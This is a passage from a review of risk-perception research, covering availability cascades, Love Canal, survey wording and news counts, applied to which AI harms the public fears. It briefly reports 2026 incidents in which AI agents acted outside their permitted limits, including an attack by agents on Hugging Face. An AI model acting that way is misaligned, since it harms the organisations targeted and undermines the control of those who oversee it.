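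Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to eliminate the effect. They advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, instead of comparing one named disease with everything else. The advice is sensible, but their experiments didn't test whether following it makes diagnoses more accurate. Harm taxonomies, which are organised lists of kinds of harm, can serve a similar purpose for AI. Whoever draws up a list still has to decide which possibilities to name, and may have missed the same ones as everybody else.

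### When naming more lowers the estimate

Unpacking sometimes lowers an estimate instead of raising it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, report that students judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" to be less likely than death from "a natural cause". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but asthma and flu are weak examples of fatal illness, and they seem to have lowered the estimate for the whole category.

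The researchers then tested this with 162 students in Britain and the United States. In one question, students read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and estimated how likely it was that she hates "some types of pets". Other students instead saw the wording "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across a set of such questions, the average estimate was 56.2 out of 100 with no example, 57.3 with a typical example, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 with an untypical one, such as horses.

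Other students memorised a list of words that included the example before they answered the ordinary question. Their estimates were about 55 for both kinds of example. Having horses fresh in memory made almost no difference unless the question named them, which availability alone does not easily explain. The results come from only seven questions, after the researchers dropped one that hadn't worked as intended, and the pattern was less consistent across questions than across students.

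Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes add up the support for the examples they consider and sometimes average it. Adding would explain why a longer list usually raises an estimate. When people average, one weak example can lower the estimate. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, had already found a pattern that looks like averaging. People very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which is logically impossible. For AI, this suggests that padding a list with far-fetched harms could make the serious ones less convincing.

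Giving a probability for each item in a list of causes can make a danger seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor told 376 people online that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants then marked how likely infection seemed on a scale without numbers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56.2 among people who read about one kind of flea. It rose to 61.1 when the text listed seven kinds, as support theory predicts, but fell to 47.9 when the text also gave each flea's own small probability.

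In another of their experiments, one group read that a medicine gave 70% of users a headache through its effect on a protein. A second group also read that it gave a further 0.001% a headache through a different protein. The second group rated a headache as less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5, even though the total risk they read about was very slightly higher. Karmarkar and Kupor think that small probabilities prompt people to consider why an outcome might not happen. If the finding extends to AI, a report that divides a 10% chance of catastrophe into ten routes of 1% each could make the danger seem smaller than one that gives only the total. Listing the ten routes without their probabilities could make it seem larger.

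## Theories of how a threat comes to dominate public attention

In nearly all of these experiments, each person answered alone. Outside the laboratory, people hear one another's answers, and a bias that is small in one person may grow or shrink as they talk. Some theories of public attention describe how such a bias could grow, while others explain attention without relying on recall.

### Availability cascades

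The best-known theory based on ease of recall is the availability cascade, which Kuran and Sunstein proposed in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) to explain why Americans demanded action on some small dangers while neglecting larger ones. In an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes it easier to recall, which leads to more talk.

Part of the process is informational. Hardly anyone can test a water supply or interpret a toxicology report, so people treat what others seem to believe as evidence. If three neighbours think a waste dump causes cancer, a fourth may conclude that they can't all be wrong, even if two of them believe it only because the first does.

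The other part is reputational. People who doubt the dump is dangerous may keep quiet, or claim to be worried, to avoid seeming callous. Newcomers can't tell real alarm from pretense, so they count both as evidence of danger. As fewer people voice doubts, the remaining doubters begin to wonder what they have missed.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start a cascade, for example by publicising a striking incident. They think many of these people, perhaps most, believe what they say. A cascade can also spread a true belief or help a good cause, and their examples include the struggle for black civil rights.

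A mass reaction is a cascade only if people influence one another. If millions of people see a plane crash on television and each independently decides that flying is dangerous, they may all be using the availability heuristic, but their reaction is not a cascade.

### An example with 100 residents

A cascade also depends on people differing in how readily they join in. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose a rumour about the water reaches a town of 100 people with these invented thresholds:

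- 5 people speak up whatever anyone else does.
- 10 speak up once 5 others have.
- 15 speak up once 15 others have.
- 30 speak up once 30 others have.
- 40 speak up once 60 others have.

The first five people to speak up prompt ten more, those 15 prompt others, and so on until the whole town is speaking up. A second town could be identical except that one of those five people would wait until five others had spoken up.

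| Round | People speaking up in the first town | People speaking up in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 |
| 5 | 100 | 4 |

In the second town, the concern stops after four people speak up, because everyone else would need to see more than four do so first. The two towns have the same water and nearly the same average threshold, 35.75 in the first and 35.80 in the second, though a visitor might assume that the first town's water was worse. An activist who persuaded one more resident of the second town to speak up would set off the whole sequence.

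One person matters this much only because of a gap in the thresholds. If the group of ten needed to hear only three people instead of five, everyone in both towns would end up speaking.

The numbers also don't show whether the 95 people who joined in later became convinced or some are pretending. Only a secret ballot would distinguish these cases.

Kuran and Sunstein conclude that similar societies can settle on very different views of the same risk. Their example is nuclear power, which the French widely accept and many Americans fear. A cascade could explain that difference, but so could France's small domestic supply of oil and gas.

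### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's most detailed case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, and the city later built a school and allowed houses on and around the site. In 1978, after years of heavy rain, officials found carcinogens in nearby basements. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the levels were low, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider them threatening.

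Local newspapers nevertheless carried frightening reports. Lois Gibbs, a housewife who had read them, went door to door with a petition and became president of a homeowners' association. Her group once took a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and President Carter declared another within days.

In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that month, though scientists later rejected the study as flawed. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its findings had little effect. In December Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

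Kuran and Sunstein find both the informational and the reputational parts of a cascade in the Love Canal story. The informational part is plausible, since residents met constantly and compared their illnesses. The evidence for the reputational part is weaker. They say officials exaggerated their concern, but their account includes no record of what those officials privately thought.

They also wrote that nobody had proved that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008) later traced 6,181 former residents and found 725 deaths between 1979 and 1996, about as many as expected from death rates in the rest of the state outside New York City. Deaths from accidents, suicide and other external causes were 41% higher than expected. The same team's *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009)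 reports no excess of cancer overall. Bladder and kidney cancers were more common than expected, but the numbers were so small that this could be chance.

Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* presents the follow-up as support for the sceptics. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, was more cautious about the mortality results, because many former residents were still young and researchers had no measurements of their exposure before 1978. Most of the follow-up also took place after the families had moved away, so low rates of illness could mean either that the site was never very dangerous or that the relocation worked. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, examined births from before the relocation and found a significantly higher rate of premature birth than in upstate New York as a whole.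 That weakens the claim that the site posed no significant risk, though it doesn't show that the public's fear was in proportion to the danger.

Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, make a different objection. They accept that Gibbs ran an availability campaign but argue that such campaigns do more good than harm, because Congress often fails to act without public pressure and scientists may never reach certainty. They cite a study of 148 Superfund sites in which 81% had maximum cancer risks above the EPA's acceptable standard. On this argument, Love Canal drew attention to a real problem even if the site itself was a poor example. Wilson and Fuchs also praise how quickly the law was enacted, which they say took just over sixteen months from Carter's declaration, but the dates they give are 28 months apart.

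These objections mainly concern whether the resulting law was a mistake, and a self-reinforcing process can produce a good law. None of them shows that there was no cascade.

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of a later book by Sunstein, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural worldviews, and that this explains disagreement about risk better than errors in reasoning do. Sunstein (2006) replies in *Misfearing* that this cultural influence is itself a product of people's limited reasoning and works partly through social influence. Both sides can explain a divided public, since Kuran and Sunstein had already allowed for small cascades within separate groups. They would make different predictions about someone who moved to a new social circle but kept the same values. If that person soon adopted the new circle's fears, social influence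 would be the better explanation.

### Amplification, news and sudden events

The geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues including Slovic proposed a broader theory in 1988, the social amplification of risk. Information about a hazard passes through scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and friends, who can strengthen or weaken the message by choosing what to pass on and how to interpret it. People's reactions then cause further effects, such as lawsuits, lower house prices and distrust of an industry. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to much stricter and more expensive regulation of nuclear power.

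The theory is useful because it also covers dangers that people play down, such as radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. But it is flexible enough to describe almost any outcome after the event. In a more demanding test, published in 1992, Ortwin Renn and colleagues compared 128 hazard events in the United States. They found that public reactions depended more on how many people had been exposed to a hazard than on how many it had injured or killed.

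News coverage itself influences which issues people consider important, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the 1968 presidential election. The voters' ranking of the issues almost perfectly matched the amount of news coverage each had received. Journalists may have been following the public's concerns, but an experiment that Shanto Iyengar and colleagues published in 1982 makes that explanation less likely. They had people watch television news for a week and secretly added stories about weaknesses in American defence for some of them. Those viewers then considered defence a more important national problem than they had before. However, someone who watched a week of stories about AI might rank it higher as a political issue without thinking a disaster any more probable.

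A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the public or political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in his book *After Disaster* (1997), and found that an event has more effect when organised groups are ready to use it. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes, but hurricanes had no comparable group and led to less debate about policy. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within about a year and a half. Automated hiring is unlikely to have a focusing event because its rejections are spread over years and thousands of applicants, though a lawsuit or a leaked document might provide one.

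Attention usually fades as well. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of five stages. At first only specialists worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, interest declines, and the problem then gets only occasional attention for a long time. Love Canal does not fit the cycle neatly, because Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems in 1987, seven years after Superfund began. Downs noted that institutions created during the enthusiastic stage often survive, which may help to explain this lasting concern.

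### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic's research on risk perception offers an explanation that does not depend on recall. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. Many of the ratings were correlated, and a statistical analysis reduced most of the variation to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both.

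Dread was the better predictor of how risky people considered a hazard and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, while experts' ratings of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely. A person with no example of a machine takeover in mind might therefore still rate it as a serious risk, because it would be uncontrollable and could kill everyone. Car crashes are easy to recall, but drivers feel in control and have lived with the danger for years. Hiring software is unfamiliar because it is new and hard to observe, but few people would dread it, so this account predicts that it gets little attention.

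*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) suggests that a terrible outcome might also get attention even if people remember no examples of it, because people often take little notice of how probable a harm is.

Kuran and Sunstein nevertheless consider availability more fundamental. They accept that people care whether a risk is controllable or threatens children, but argue that people learn this largely from what others say. This is reasonable, but it makes the theories harder to test, because news coverage may create dread. Slovic's studies measured worry and the demand for regulation, not the amount of newspaper coverage.

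### Who gains from attention to a threat

Some threats get attention because people benefit from promoting them. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of stories about suicide at Christmas. The suicide rate is not unusually high then, but suicide hotlines need donations, and people are more willing to donate before the tax year ends. Journalists get a seasonal story without much work. The people who run the hotlines may be sincere, and the money may save lives.

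Opposing interests can also produce rival campaigns. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The group planned to repeat its message in so many outlets that ordinary consumers couldn't avoid it. Apple sales fell sharply. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and Kuran and Sunstein treat the episode as a false alarm.

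Negin disagrees in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*. He points out that the EPA decided later in 1989 to ban Alar because of its long-term risks, and he attributes the scare's reputation as a hoax largely to a food industry publicity campaign. When the president of the American Council on Science and Health wrote to defend Alar, Negin replied that the council's funders included Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal. Kuran and Sunstein cite a report from the same council when they say that later studies found no abnormal health trends at Love Canal. The council's funding is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

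In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) argues that talk of an all-powerful technology attracts investors, and that discussing what AI might do on its own distracts people from what companies are choosing to do with it now. She accepts that many of the people who warn of extinction are sincere. She also notes that the alarm has led more lawmakers to take regulation seriously, which is the opposite of what companies would want if they were spreading it to avoid accountability.

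A company can benefit from a fear that it did not cause. Companies' interests also differ. A firm that sells hiring software does best if nobody discusses AI harms of any kind, while a developer might welcome safety rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Interests probably do more to explain which warnings people issue than which ones the public remembers.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

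Almost every theory can explain why a machine takeover gets attention, because it is easy to picture, dreadful, unfamiliar and good for selling newspapers. To test whether ease of recall or dread better explains attention, researchers need harms for which the two differ. A chatbot's invented citation is easy to recall but hardly dreadful. A gradual and irreversible loss of human control over the economy is hard to picture, but people may dread it once someone describes it. One group could list the AI harms that come to mind, and another could rate a full set of harms for dread and unfamiliarity. Researchers could then check whether the lists or the ratings better predict how much people read and talk about each harm over the following months.

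If the cascade account is right, the same people with the same information could have ended up worried about something else. In 2006 Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested a similar idea with music. They divided thousands of listeners among eight separate online worlds, where people could see how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds, although the very best rarely did badly. A similar experiment could give several online communities the same set of reports about AI harms. It would support the cascade account if the communities settled on different main worries, but if they all chose the most dreadful harm, who spoke first would matter much less.

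Detecting the reputational part requires comparing what people say publicly with what they say anonymously. Officials and AI researchers could answer the same questions both ways. Under Kuran and Sunstein's theory, they might exaggerate their fear of extinction in public to seem responsible, or hide it to avoid ridicule.

Researchers can isolate the effect of news coverage by using the competition for space between unrelated stories. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found in 2007 that the United States was less likely to send relief after foreign disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, when there was less room for them in the news. If an AI incident during the Olympics caused less concern than a similar one in a quiet week, the difference would probably be due to coverage, not danger.

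Birkland's findings imply that incidents such as the 2026 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face should have the most lasting effect where organised groups have proposals ready. If Downs is right, attention will later fall even if the agents have become no safer. A fall after real safety improvements would not be evidence for his cycle, because people would have good reason to worry less.

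Houser's account predicts that companies will change their message when their incentives change. Researchers could compare what a developer says about catastrophe when it is raising money with what it says when legislators propose a costly limit on its models. Self-interest would explain the developer's warnings well if they fade as the limit becomes likely, but much less well if the developer keeps issuing them and supports the limit even though its competitors would not have to obey it.

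## Surveys of what people fear from AI

Most pollsters who ask about AI harms give people a list and have them rate how likely or worrying each item is. Fewer let people name their own fears. The ratings show how people feel about a harm once someone has mentioned it, but not whether they would have thought of it unprompted.

### Fears from a list

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 American adults on the impact they expected AI to have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. It covered seven areas in February and March and the other six in June and July. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one. Majorities also expected AI to be bad for children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). Medical research was the only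 area with more optimists than pessimists.

People knew about leaked passwords and layoffs long before chatbots, so these familiar harms ranked high in the survey, as the availability account predicts. But the 13 areas it listed did not include a machine takeover, so respondents could not choose it.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. The center interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control, a concern from science fiction, as extremely or very important. About as many said the same of protecting workers, a more familiar concern. However, "human control" can mean anything from preventing a takeover to having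 a bank employee check a loan decision, and people could rate every goal as important.

Pollsters ask about job losses more consistently than about any other harm. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. CBS News (2026) put a similar question to about 2,060 adults on 13–15 May, and 65% expected fewer jobs. But only 30% of employed respondents in Quinnipiac's March poll were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

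A Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in April found a smaller gap of the same kind, with 38% saying AI hurt people's daily lives and 30% saying it hurt their own (Balara, 2026). One explanation is that people have read many predictions of mass unemployment but know few colleagues who have lost work to AI. In the studies of causes of death, cases among people's own acquaintances influenced their estimates more than the news did. But the answers about jobs may also be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, most workers would be right to expect that there would be fewer jobs and that they would keep theirs.

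In Annenberg's June–July survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. If recalled failures were the main source of concern, heavy users should be the most worried, because they have more chances to see AI fail. But they have also seen it succeed, and people who dislike AI tend to avoid it. The two groups' answers on privacy were almost identical, at 69% and 68%. Users can see a chatbot's wrong answers, but they usually can't see what happens to their data.

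### Questions about human survival

The share of people who seem to fear extinction ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending largely on how pollsters ask. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) appeared on 30 September, and YouGov had earlier asked about technology in general.

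| Source | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| YouGov | Their concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% were very or somewhat concerned |
| Landymore | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Their concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

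The questions behind the 27% in June and the two-thirds in September are too different to conclude that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer. A person who thinks there is a one in five chance of extinction might call it "unlikely" in June and "moderate" in September without changing their mind.

The gap between YouGov and Quinnipiac is more surprising. YouGov's question about "a technology" ending the human race covers AI, so its figure should be at least as high as Quinnipiac's, but it is lower. Later events may explain some of the difference. Wording probably explains some too, since it is easier to believe that AI "could potentially" threaten survival than that a technology will end the human race.

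Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% who were concerned about human survival therefore can't all have had autonomous AI in mind as their main worry. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI, for example, could believe both that AI threatens human survival and that people are the bigger problem.

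Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse by people. That overstates the result, because a forced choice only counts how many people put each danger first, and many of them may have found the choice close. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many of those who put human misuse first must be worried about both. A third of the public is also a large share to choose a harm that few people have experienced.

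Few of the voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction treat it as a top political issue. Only 6% of all voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Subtracting that 25% from everyone who thought extinction likely leaves about 2% of voters who thought so and also named AI. They are about one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely, barely more than the share among all voters. The published percentages are rounded, so this is approximate, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had little effect on whether people made it a priority. They may doubt that any politician can do much about it, or they may think extinction is far off.

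### Fears in people's own words

Open-ended questions come closer to measuring what people recall. When the polling firm Civiqs (2025) asked people to explain in their own words why they considered AI unsafe, the main reason they gave was that it produces inaccurate output. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked a similar open-ended question of people who rated AI's risks to society as high. Their most common worry was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, for example by making people too lazy to think for themselves.

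Neither set of answers put a machine takeover first, which weakens the claim that films determine what people fear. People may have seen more ordinary problems that week, such as an invented fact on a screen or a nephew who no longer writes his own essays. But both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, and the wording of their questions still steered people's answers. "Unsafe" may suggest a faulty product, while "risks to society" invites a broader answer.

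Giving people a list of options can greatly change survey results. In 1987 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Only about 2% mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When another group was offered those four problems and allowed to name a different one, 60% chose from the list. The researchers also asked about the most important event or change of the previous 50 years. About 1% named the invention of the computer unprompted, but about 30% picked it from a list.

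Open answers aren't necessarily more accurate than choices from a list, because people who chose the computer from a list may have considered it important but not thought of it as an "event". For AI harms, an open question better measures salience, while a list better measures what people would worry about if reminded.

Interviews show that one person can picture AI's dangers in different ways. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Associated Press reporters spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main worry was losing his job. "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks," he said, running day and night along the interstate. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", but added that he didn't know where AI would end up. Although the film was easy to recall, he worried more about his own job. This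 is only one interview, and reporters tend to print the most vivid things people tell them.

### Before and after the incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted outside their permitted limits. According to *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* (Capelouto, 2026), governments took a harder line as reports of attacks involving agents accumulated. Until then, people had known machines that disobey their makers mostly from fiction. If memorable events drive concern, answers to the same survey question should have shown more worry in autumn than in spring.

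Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI are snapshots, and that comparable figures over a long period are rare. Apart from Quinnipiac's and Annenberg's series, the most useful series comes from a question that Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have repeated since March, described in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026).

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
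|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41.9% (February–March) | 39.5% (June–July) |
| Oppose new data centres in your area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 48.9% (February–March) | 60.6% (June–July) |

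Answers to the three questions about AI's overall effects hardly changed. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults in March, so a fall of two percentage points could easily be chance. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll reached a record high and made a headline, but the September poll of 1,277 people alone had a margin of error of three points. Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July, too early to show any effect of the September debate.

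Quinnipiac recorded a much bigger change before the summer. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The disclosures came later, so they can't have caused that rise.

This is evidence against the idea that a run of alarming incidents quickly makes people more afraid of AI in every respect, but it is weaker evidence about fear of rogue agents specifically. An agent that breaks into a company's systems doesn't obviously affect anyone's "day-to-day life", so a person could have become far more worried about loss of control and still given Quinnipiac the same answer as in March. The best comparison would use the question about human survival, asked in the same words before and after the incidents, but these polls include no matching figure for the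 73% from September.

There are some signs of a rise that these questions missed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey on 18–21 September. A question about how serious the risks are could pick up a new fear of rogue agents more easily than one about daily life.

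Even a clear rise would have several possible causes. Landymore reports that, in the same month as the Politico poll, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading companies to slow down together. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed news about such calls. As with the warnings about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, some people may have become worried because they trusted the experts. Only 26% of Politico's respondents thought the warnings were a marketing stunt, though Quinnipiac found that 74% of its respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A congressional election was also approaching, and both parties were arguing about data centres.

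Opposition to building a data centre nearby rose by almost 12 points in four months, which shows that opinion can change fast. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed in both rounds, opposition rose by 12.5 points, so the change wasn't due to a different set of respondents. Data centres are large, noisy and easy to picture nearby, which fits the availability account. But they also raise practical questions about electricity bills and land, and people may simply have learned more about them.

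Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in August 2026, almost the same as in late 2024. Over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Party loyalty might explain these opposite shifts, but ease of recall alone can't, unless the two groups were following different news.

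The apparent trend also depends on the starting year. In Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so alarm appears to be growing if the series starts in 2025 but almost unchanged if it starts in 2023.

### Recognising what went wrong

Li and colleagues asked 960 participants about concrete harms, using 24 short scenarios in which someone uses an imaginary chatbot called Waso and something goes wrong. They invented the chatbot so that opinions of ChatGPT or its rivals wouldn't affect the answers, but based many of the scenarios on real incidents. They randomly assigned participants to scenarios, an average of 40 to each.

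Some of Waso's failures are obvious from its output, such as the claim that no African country begins with K and the advice to put down a dog that has diarrhoea. Others originate much earlier, in problems with how developers collected and used data. For example, Waso reproduces long passages from a paywalled news article, or supplies a real person's name and email address in response to a request for fun places to visit.

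Participants were better at spotting failures in the output than failures caused by decisions about design, data and release, which fits the answers Civiqs collected. Li and colleagues cite a separate study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, in which people rated most chatbot risks as unlikely, except for misinformation and unhelpful answers.

But tracing a bad answer to its cause is hard, even for specialists. Li and colleagues asked eight experts in responsible AI which failure each scenario showed, and as a result moved two scenarios to different categories, including the one about the paywalled article. A participant might have seen that copying the article was wrong, and worried about it, without guessing that the fault lay in the data collection. The study therefore shows more about how well people can diagnose failures than about which harms frighten them.

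The questionnaire's format also excluded some of the harms people are most likely to overlook. The researchers left out heavy use of resources such as electricity because it doesn't usually show up in one person's conversation with a chatbot. For the same reason, a scenario of this kind could hardly show the blanket rejections in the pymetrics hiring records.

Earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a narrow set of social risks from AI, but these participants described a wide range once they had a specific situation to think about. People who give short answers to open questions may therefore know of more dangers than they mention, but lack a specific situation to prompt them.

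### How the questions shape the answers

Earlier questions in a survey bring things to mind that affect how people answer later ones. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send back the news as they saw it. Only 36% agreed when this question came first. When people had already said whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% agreed, presumably because refusing would have looked unfair. Similarly, someone who has just told a pollster that AI could threaten human survival may find it harder to say that developers should continue at full speed. Pollsters can reduce the problem by asking questions in a random order, though this only spreads the effect across the questions and doesn't remove it.

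People also tend to agree with statements put to them separately. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a newspaper could report only one of the figures and describe the public as fearful or hopeful.

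The form of the answer can matter even more when people judge very unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2% when people gave a percentage. Others saw examples of rare events for comparison and answered in the form "one in X", and their median was about one in 30 million. Most people evidently have no settled number in mind and form one partly in response to the question. Polls that offer "moderate" as an option are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows what probability a respondent means by it.

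Respondents may not be thinking of the same technology. Pollsters who ask whether "AI" will do more harm than good usually leave people to decide what the word covers. By contrast, when Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in February whether they owned a thermostat that uses AI, it first explained that some thermostats learn a household's heating and cooling patterns. Without such an explanation, one person may picture a chatbot and another a drone, and an incident involving agents could change what both picture without changing the poll's totals. Annenberg's question about AI's impact on "U.S. competition with China" is also ambiguous. A negative impact could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous, and 30% of people answered that they weren't sure.

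Even a well-worded survey can't establish, from answers collected at one time, that people fear a harm because it comes easily to mind. Experiments that show risk messages to randomly chosen people can separate some of the possible causes. Pollsters could also learn more from ordinary surveys by asking a random half of their sample to name harms before showing them a list. If the harms people named first in spring were the ones whose ratings rose most after a related incident in autumn, salience would look like part of the reason. If ratings rose just as much for harms that hardly anyone had named, people would more likely be responding to the news itself.

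## Counts of AI harms in news, incident records and policy documents

Published texts, unlike answers to most polls, show which harms journalists, developers and officials raised unprompted. If films and recent disasters largely determine which AI harms get attention, much of the news about AI harms should cover ones that resemble them, and harms that are hard to picture should rarely appear.

### News coverage from 2022 to 2024

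In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a 2025 preprint, Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos counted AI harms in English-language news from 27 countries. They searched a news database for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" and "self-driving car", and found about 1.2 million. They kept the 163,314 from national outlets whose political leaning a ratings website had assessed, and could download 42,853 of them. Most of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online.

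GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, did most of the analysis. It picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each negative effect in one sentence and sorted the summaries into categories. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. An article could count towards several categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, interference in elections | 50.6% |
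| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, bias, breach of copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, lost creativity, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 8.29% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.24% |
| Environmental | Use of electricity and water, mining for metals | 1.86% |

Existential risks appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all those the researchers downloaded. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the 16,312, more than three times as many. News in these years clearly did not focus on killer robots, which is evidence against the idea that films set the agenda. It is weaker evidence against the idea that familiar harms in general set it, because lost jobs and lies are familiar too. Environmental damage, which has no villain and usually no identifiable victim, hardly appeared,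 although this was before the public arguments over data centres in 2026.

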